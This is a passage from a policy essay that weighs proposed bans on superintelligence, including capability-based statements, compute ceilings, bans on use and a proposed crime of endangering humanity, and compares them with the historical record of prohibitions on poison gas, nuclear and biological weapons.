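The best-known appeal for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), also defines what it would forbid by capability. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which an introductory note describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The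 statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety reports that the signatories included five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

The statement is short enough for people to remember and sign, but a prosecutor would struggle to apply it. A system could be far better than any human at hacking and AI research and still fall outside the description because it was mediocre at many other things. The statement doesn't define when development begins, though several companies already say that superintelligence is their goal, or identify who would measure scientific consensus and public support. The signatories wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and these gaps probably helped, since people who would disagree about the details could all sign.

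Sanders and Casar had to be more exact, because their American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for some violations. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that this included chatbots already on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill unveiled on 23 September 2026 instead covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The drug company would have had reason to worry about the first wording, but under the second it could argue that its model excels only at chemistry and AI engineering. However, Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI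 designs better AI without human input.

Recursive self-improvement is also the subject of AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September with two of the organisations behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The earlier campaign listed several areas of unacceptable risk. The new statement puts recursive self-improvement first and asks governments to limit it until it can be done safely. It criticises the fact that AI companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and calls on governments to use those limits as the basis for a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

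The new statement has some advantages over the one from 2025. It concerns something engineers do, which an auditor could look for in a company's records, and it calls for an authority with power over systems a company uses only internally. The drug company would never release its copies, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would miss them. But the statement leaves governments to set the threshold. Companies have used software to help design software for decades, and someone would have to decide when the engineer's part had become too small.

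### Banning an input

Drafters who want something that inspectors can count usually choose computing power. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations, and the total roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Miotti's 2023 draft would ban any system above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and oblige states to regulate everything above 10²¹. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has the same ceiling. It limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations and requires approval for anything above 10²², which sixteen H100 chips could reach in about a week.

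Some companies have already trained models above the ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They point out that arms control agreements have often used numerical limits to avoid disputes over wording. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

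A limit on floating-point operations, unlike a limit on kilotons, would allow more capable AI each year, because each operation becomes more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations two years after a treaty took effect would achieve what had needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, more than twice the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. To keep the most capable legal AI from improving, members would have to cut the ceiling to a ninth of its original level in two years and to about a hundredth, or 10²², in a little over four. Sixteen chips can perform that many operations in a week.

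Both drafts address the problem. Miotti's would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. The 2025 draft restricts research into better training methods, which would slow the decline if the restriction worked. But only processes that change the numbers inside a model count toward the allowance, so a developer can still make a model more useful with better prompts, or with software that lets many copies divide up a task.

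A ceiling on computing power would also restrict large projects that threaten nobody. The 2025 draft therefore allows exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but this would give developers of non-exempt systems a reason to describe their work as medical.

Suppose the drug company spends 8 × 10²² operations on the model it downloaded and 9 × 10²³ on the successor. Both runs are just within the ceilings. Under Miotti's draft, the company could go ahead once it showed that it was following the safety rules, unless the result counted as human-level AI, which the draft bans separately. Under the 2025 draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve both runs, and the company could use only training methods from an approved list. The 2025 draft would probably stop the project, mainly because the methods that the copies had just invented would not be on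 that list.

A limit of 10²⁴ operations on AI training is somewhat arbitrary, like the legal alcohol limit for drivers, and nobody thinks a training run becomes wrong just by exceeding it slightly. A technical limit can acquire moral force, as the alcohol limit did when people came to despise drunk driving. But they had seen many people die in crashes, and large training runs have no such victims.

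### Banning a use

It is much easier to agree that some uses of AI are wrong. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to stop the American government from spending money on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". Hardly anyone defends letting software start a nuclear war, and a government that promises not to allow it gives up no weapons or chips.

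The difficulty is defining "meaningful", a word diplomats have also argued over in talks on autonomous weapons. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is formally in control. A government could satisfy the rule by keeping a person in the chain of command while making it very hard for that person to say no.

The European Union's AI Act, a broader example, forbids practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and using AI to exploit people's age or disability. The lawyer observes that companies may still build such systems internally, and that the penalties are mainly fines. Rules on use can prevent serious abuses, but they do little about a system that acts against its developer's wishes, because nobody chose that use. The drug company could continue its work while complying with both rules.

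Bans based on outcome or use come closest to the moral clarity of the murder prohibition. But a ban based on outcome is very hard to apply before a disaster, and a ban based on use leaves building superintelligence legal. Limits on computing power are easier to apply, but they forbid something most people have no feelings about. A workable treaty would probably combine these approaches, as the 2025 draft does. It names the destruction of humanity as the danger and counts computing operations to prevent it.

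### A crime of endangering humanity

The closest legal counterpart to murder is "postericide", a proposed international offence that is not yet law. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon set it out in *Endangering Humanity* (2017), thinking mainly of climate change. It would cover systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the extinction or near-extinction of humanity. A prosecutor could act before anyone died, which answers the complaint that a rule about extinction comes too late. Because it requires intent or recklessness, the offence also keeps much of what makes murder seem worse than a breach of regulations.

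The idea suits AI better than climate change in one respect, because no single oil company's emissions could plausibly bring humanity close to extinction, whereas Yudkowsky and others think a single AI project could. But a court would still have to decide whether the conduct was "fit" to have that effect, and the expert witnesses would disagree. Criminal law is supposed to tell people in advance what they may not do, and an engineer could fairly say she had no way of knowing which training run would be a crime.

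In English law a person is reckless only if he knows about a risk and unreasonably takes it. Nobody at the drug company would be guilty, because nobody there has thought about extinction. Researchers who study the danger and publish their estimates would supply evidence against themselves. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, though he considers the risk from present models low. A law of postericide might discourage companies from making such estimates. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every developer to assess the risk, but an ordinary regulator would then do much of the work.

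Jurisdiction would be a problem too. The International Criminal Court can normally try only crimes committed on its members' territory or by their citizens. Neither the United States nor China is a member, and either could veto a referral by the Security Council.

### Whether people think it is wrong

Americans are worried about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Some 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job.

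Support for stronger measures depends on how pollsters describe them. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, which would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported it, including a majority of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. A few days later, a Politico poll asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or let it continue. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent wanted a pause, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States should develop it faster than China.

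These answers are compatible, because a person can want useful AI, want it to come more slowly, and want nobody to build a superintelligence. Superintelligence has been unpopular since at least 2023, when Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building it.

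However, people can oppose something without thinking it wrong, and none of these questions covered whether respondents thought it wrong. People oppose new motorways and high taxes, for example, without regarding anyone involved as a criminal. The results suggest that a ban could win votes in the United States, but they are weak evidence that Americans would shun a neighbour who worked for an AI company. They provide no evidence about opinion in China or anywhere else.

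Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is as well as what to do about it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The figure was as high as 51 per cent for other questions worded slightly differently, so about half or more of the researchers put the risk below 10 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that trying to restrict it to a few hands would make society less resilient.

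Even people who accept the danger often work on the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. He supports a ban, speaking for himself and not the company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

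People who fear superintelligence but help build it usually explain that somebody else would build it anyway. Elon Musk has said something similar about his own part in the race. This is a serious argument about what one person can achieve, but no court would acquit a hired killer because his client could easily have found another. Thoughtful people make the argument openly and their colleagues accept it, which shows that building superintelligence is far from taboo, even among those who fear it most.

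Governments do not agree on what makes AI dangerous. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, said on the *Global Dispatches* podcast that Western governments and campaigners first treated AI as a matter of human rights, while many developing countries wanted to discuss development and access to the technology. When negotiators raised safety, some of these countries suspected a new version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would keep AI out of their reach. Dwan thinks more governments now accept that they need to talk about safety, but she describes this as very recent. The leaders who signed the Finnish call seem to have had this suspicion in mind, since they asked for stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

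The United States government currently disputes even the meaning of "superintelligence". Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reports. He had also directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. If that usage spread, an international ban on superintelligence would read to American officials like a ban on all AI.

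## Whether bans on using a weapon have held: poison gas and nuclear weapons

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had them. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. They have used it far less since then, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

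If a norm produced this restraint, the restraint is the best evidence that condemnation can control powerful states without inspectors or police. It is closer to evidence for Hobbes if the states held back because they feared being gassed or bombed in return. Cases in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind are the most useful for deciding between these explanations.

### How gas became a special weapon

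In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald say that delegates accepted the Hague Declaration largely because they did not think it mattered much. It applied only to wars between countries that had joined it, and it lapsed if a country that had not joined entered the war. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French trenches. The declaration covered shells, not cylinders, so Germany could claim to have kept to the wording. Germans also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by 1918 it had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

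The rule failed its first test, but diplomats kept citing it. Price and Tannenwald think the prohibition that followed owed much to accident. After the war, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening predictions. The public came to fear gas more than the danger warranted, although soldiers can protect themselves against it better than against most new weapons.

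At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and pushed through a complete ban on using it first. The treaty never came into force, but its gas clause became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to either text if they couldn't have said they were only repeating the 1899 rule. This is some encouragement for people who want a declaration on AI that nobody can yet enforce, though the gas rule gained its strength only after a war in which both sides had broken it.

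The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas but let countries make and store it. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, so they promised only not to use it first. The US Senate would not approve even this limited ban. Senator David Reed complained that it would force American soldiers to shoot and bayonet enemies whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm. The United States did not join until 1975.

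### Gas against people who had none

Italy had ratified the protocol before it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within three months its aircraft were dropping mustard gas on soldiers, many of them barefoot, and on villages. Ethiopia had no gas to use in return and hardly any masks. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion, but they did not cover oil. It lifted them in July 1936, days after Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to its assembly.

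Other countries also used gas against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Spain used mustard gas against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s, Japan used gas in China from 1937, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. One would expect this pattern if fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint elsewhere.

Another explanation, from Price and Tannenwald, is that the norm was real but many of the people who held it did not think it covered everyone. Regulating war was one mark of a civilised country, and the Hague Declaration protected only the countries that had joined it. Italy defended itself by saying that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the countries that Europeans considered civilised were mostly the ones that could make gas.

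### Why armies did not use gas in Europe

When war began in 1939, many people expected gas attacks on cities, and the British government had already handed out some 38 million gas masks. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but apart from a few isolated incidents, no army used gas on the battlefield in Europe.

Historians usually give several reasons why Germany and the Allies largely refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side threatened to retaliate. Governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the Geneva Protocol reinforced that feeling. The armed forces were also badly prepared to use it. Fear of retaliation was clearly important. Churchill announced in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders had been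 told that the Allies probably had them too.

Churchill himself had few moral objections to using gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of whether using it would help Britain. He called it absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the First World War. The chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, saying he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The military's opposition seems to have mattered more than moral objections, though he evidently expected both.

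The political scientist Jeffrey Legro thought the armed forces themselves mattered most. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), he compared gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit before the Second World War, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. A 1936 treaty quite clearly required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany accepted the rule but soon abandoned it, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Each side also feared having its own cities bombed, but both ended up bombing the other's.

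Legro concluded that neither written rules nor fear of retaliation could explain why gas was different. He thought the explanation was military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to win wars. The German army, for example, believed in fast attacks, and gas slowed down both sides. The German submarine service, by contrast, had built its whole idea of war around sinking merchant ships.

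Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of preparation needs an explanation too. Officers had neglected gas partly because law and public opinion made it doubtful that they would ever be allowed to use it. They also ask why armies should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs. Fear of retaliation deters a country from using a particular weapon only if both sides regard using it as crossing a line, and Price and Tannenwald think decades of treaties and speeches had made gas such a weapon. Legro's comparison makes it unlikely that the Geneva Protocol alone would have kept gas out of the war, but the protocol may well have made it easier for generals who disliked gas to keep neglecting it.

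The Pacific war is better evidence for the norm. American troops were fighting Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. Price and Tannenwald say that Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas. President Roosevelt, who detested gas, had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use it first, and the country kept that promise despite terrible casualties on Iwo Jima and Okinawa. The same government firebombed Japanese cities, so a general reluctance to kill does not explain why it didn't use gas.

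Price and Tannenwald also cite several later wars in which the stronger side refrained from using gas against an enemy that had none. Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented French units using toxic gas against fighters in caves in Algeria. In Vietnam, the United States pumped tear gas into tunnels and insisted that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

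### Iraq and the weak response

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops on a large scale in 1983 and later added nerve agents. In March 1984, UN experts confirmed that both had been used. The Security Council issued statements, one of which named Iraq in 1986, but imposed no penalty. Iran was unpopular, and several powerful governments did not want it to win. The United States restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and gave it intelligence on Iranian forces. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. The Security Council's next resolution condemned the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them.

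Price and Tannenwald find some evidence of the norm even in Iraq's case. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then said it supported the general prohibition and was only defending its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they could see things differently because they lived on a "civilized continent". Nobody repeated the German argument of 1915 that gas was no worse than artillery. Price (2013) similarly observed that both sides in Syria's civil war denied using gas.

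Price explained in an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that such denials reinforce the idea that gas is aberrant, even when they come from a government that is using it. He also thinks that long periods without gas strengthened the taboo, because people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on it as they did to pictures of bombed cities. This plausibly explains what people came to believe, but the taboo did not protect the people of Halabja. Governments that shared it had enough influence over Iraq to punish it for using gas, but chose not to because they had other priorities. A norm on dangerous AI would face the same problem if the violator were an ally of the governments able to enforce it.

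### Nuclear weapons against enemies without them

The United States had no taboo on nuclear weapons in 1945. Price and Tannenwald describe the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of the campaign against Japanese cities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted to drop as many bombs as were ready.

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used afterwards. It works well for the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s, when each could devastate the other. But Tannenwald (*The Nuclear Taboo*, 1999) points out that it can't explain why nuclear powers also held back against countries without nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. To find out why, she examined what American officials said to each other during three wars.

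In Korea, the United States had a large nuclear advantage. When China entered the war in late 1950, American military chiefs gave practical reasons for not using atomic bombs. They had few to spare, saw few good targets and worried that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening. Officials also feared the political consequences. A State Department officer warned that even if an atomic bomb did no more damage than ordinary ones, the effect on world opinion would be vastly different. After President Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

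His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had fewer doubts. He told his advisers that atomic bombs were simply another weapon, and in March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" around them had to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". These meetings were private, so the two men were not saying this to intimidate an enemy. In May the National Security Council approved a plan that included atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that this was partly luck, but thinks the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and so gave the talks time to succeed.

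The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although its enemy had none and there were plenty of suitable targets, such as ports and railways. Officials worried that nuclear attacks might bring China into the war, though they disagreed bitterly about how likely that was. Several also thought using the bomb was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted years later that world opinion had played no part in the decision.

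The most telling evidence is how the US government responded to people who wanted to discuss nuclear weapons. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, proposed designs in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles at the enemy, with only conventional effects on the target. State Department planners rejected even a version with the explosion taking place inside the United States. In 1968, William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending a besieged base. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

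Richard Nixon did not share this reluctance. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger drew up a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald thinks that Nixon probably did not believe using nuclear weapons was wrong, but that he was restrained by other people's belief that it was.

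She argues that by the Gulf War of 1991, few American leaders needed restraining. Iraq's troops were massed in open desert, where small nuclear weapons could have hit them without killing many civilians. President Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons, even if Iraq used chemical ones. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, told the defence secretary that they shouldn't even think about using them. Powell also gives a practical reason in his memoirs. A study he ordered anyway found that destroying a single Iraqi division would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons.

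Tannenwald notes that the stigma on nuclear weapons may have made other destructive methods look more acceptable than they should have. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and wrecked electricity and water systems that Iraqi civilians depended on. A taboo on superintelligence could similarly make any system just short of it seem harmless.

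### Taboo or prudent tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepted much of this history but not the word "taboo". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argued that leaders held back mainly because they cared about their country's reputation and feared setting a precedent. Every year without a nuclear attack increased the harm that ordering one would do to a leader's reputation. He called this a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo because a government can weigh it against other interests. People do not usually make detailed plans to break a taboo, yet most nuclear powers still plan for circumstances in which they would use the weapons first.

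If a taboo is defined strictly, as a rule people hardly consider breaking, Paul seems right about Eisenhower and Nixon. Both considered using the bomb and either decided the drawbacks were too great or never had to decide. McNamara and Sununu fit Tannenwald's description better. But some of her evidence comes from interviews and memoirs, and an official who has both practical and moral reasons for a decision will often prefer to be remembered for the moral one. The records of private meetings in 1953 are more convincing, because Eisenhower and Dulles were complaining about the norm and had no reason to invent it.

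The two accounts also agree that other people's condemnation matters. Even on Paul's view, a leader who uses nuclear weapons loses his reputation only because others condemn it. Eisenhower held back more because he feared that condemnation than because he found using the weapons unthinkable. A norm can therefore influence leaders who do not believe in it, as long as they need the goodwill of people who do.

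### What the public says it would accept

If public revulsion restrains leaders, its strength matters. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this in an experiment on a representative sample of American adults. Each person read an invented news report about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on it. Both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the researchers randomly varied the conventional attack's chance.

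| Chance that the conventional attack succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 19 per cent |
| 70 per cent | about 39 per cent |
| 45 per cent | just over half |

Press, Sagan and Valentino found that most people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when doing so did not make success less likely, but many changed their minds when it did. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with few of the features of a taboo.

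Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), used a scenario closer to the one Truman had faced. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can press on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by destroying an Iranian city. The sample was again drawn to represent American adults. When a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred it to continuing the invasion. At two million deaths the figure fell to about 48 per cent, but nearly 60 per cent still said they would approve if the president ordered the attack. When conventional bombs would kill the 100,000 civilians instead, support was higher, with about two-thirds preferring the bombing to the invasion. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that public support for sparing civilians is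 "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

Later studies suggest that people's answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that most Americans did think it was wrong to target civilians, and that people were less willing to support the attack if they were first asked to consider law or ethics. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that attitudes can also shift with the arguments people meet in the press. A real president would have to decide amid such arguments. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out the political stakes people would face in a real dispute about nuclear weapons.

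American planners in 1950 expected foreigners, even allies, to condemn an American nuclear attack more than Americans would, and the officials Tannenwald describes had the same worry. Schwartz (2024) tested that belief in an experiment on people in the United States and India, varying which country used the weapon. In his summary for Lawfare, he reports that support was no lower when an ally or partner used it than when the respondents' own government did. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by foreign countries. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation. Condemnation from friendly countries may therefore be weaker than leaders have assumed, although the assumption itself can restrain them.

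The surveys also cover the wrong people for some purposes, since the public does not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A norm held mainly by a small group of officials can work for decades, but it depends on who gets those jobs.

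### Nuclear threats since 2022

Vladimir Putin tested the norm in a different way when he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. In September he said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory, which he claimed would soon include parts of Ukraine. A few days later he said that the United States had set a precedent at Hiroshima. In November 2024 Russia changed its official doctrine to allow the use of nuclear weapons in more circumstances.

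Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by then, even after Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region. Scholars who emphasise deterrence think Russia's nuclear weapons kept NATO troops out of Ukraine, while American warnings of catastrophic consequences helped stop Russia from going further. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so nuclear retaliation could have come only from countries that had never promised to defend it. A nuclear attack might also have achieved little against troops spread along a long front.

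Those who emphasise the norm point to the reaction of countries that had not joined the sanctions on Russia. In November 2022 Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared both inadmissible. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had told Russia not to use them. Russia needed Chinese and Indian trade, so their disapproval could damage it.

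Tannenwald herself warned in *Is Using Nuclear Weapons Still Taboo?* (2022) that the world was starting to forget the horror of nuclear war and that no norm is certain to survive. Even threats that nobody carries out could weaken the norm against using nuclear weapons, because other governments learn from them that the weapons are useful for seizing territory. Russia's restraint is consistent with a taboo, with Paul's tradition and with ordinary fear, and historians are unlikely to determine what explains it before they can read the Kremlin's records.

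### Using a weapon and building one

The norms on gas and nuclear weapons restrict only their use. The Geneva Protocol left each country free to stockpile gas, and delegates at Washington had thought their own ban unimportant because it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The nuclear taboo grew stronger while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. By 1990 both countries also had enormous stocks of chemical weapons. Banning the weapons themselves took separate treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

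Proposals to forbid building superintelligence would require more of governments than bans on using a weapon do. Under a ban on first use, a country can keep the weapon in case its rival cheats, and fear of retaliation then supports the norm, as it did with poison gas in Europe in the Second World War. A country that gave up building superintelligence would have nothing equivalent in reserve. Breaches would also be harder to detect, since a training run causes no explosion and leaves no injured survivors.

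*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The long record of restraint in using nuclear weapons may be a lesson of this kind. It depended on weapons that stayed unused until somebody decided to launch them, whereas a superintelligence might act without a human decision.

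A ban on use can discourage preparation somewhat. Armies that doubted they would ever be allowed to use gas trained less for it, and Tannenwald thinks Truman's reluctance to treat the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon delayed American planning for its use on the battlefield. But German chemists developed tabun and sarin after the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of gas in war. Germany then kept thousands of tonnes of tabun through the Second World War without using it in battle, which the protocol allowed because it did not ban possession. A similar ban on using superintelligence would still let a company build one, which is what critics want to forbid.

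## Whether bans on building a weapon have held: biological, chemical and nuclear arms

Most governments have joined three treaties that go further than the Geneva Protocol and forbid having a weapon at all, though one of them exempts five countries. The treaties differ in how members check on one another and how they can respond to cheating, so comparing them gives some idea of how much inspections and penalties help a ban hold. The comparison is rough because the weapons differ too, and a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

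| Treaty | Who checks | What members can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nobody | Ask for an explanation, or complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | A standing organisation inspects declared weapons and chemical plants, and other sites if a member requests it | Suspend the offender's rights, recommend joint measures, or go to the Security Council |
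| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons | The agency's board can report the offender to the Security Council |

### A promise without inspectors

President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His advisers thought germs acted too slowly and unpredictably to be of much use in battle, and that a cheap way to kill whole populations would mainly help countries too poor to build nuclear weapons. The convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory can keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but not tonnes of it.

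The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines but also developed weapons for the army. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat eventually employed more than 30,000 people, about half of all workers in the Soviet germ weapons programme. A plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. Scholars dispute some of Alibek's claims, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described a similarly vast programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

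Soviet scientists had told their leaders that genetic engineering would make much better germ weapons possible. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped its program, but had no good way to prove this without inspectors.

On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, though two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so in 1980, but some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible. Meselson could visit the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where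 the victims had been that day and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Biopreparat stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private rather than take Pasechnik's evidence to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop. Russia later let foreigners see more of Biopreparat but never let them into the country's military laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the programme ended.

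No government used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council until October 2022. Russia then accused the United States of supporting germ weapons work in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### Why the talks on inspection failed

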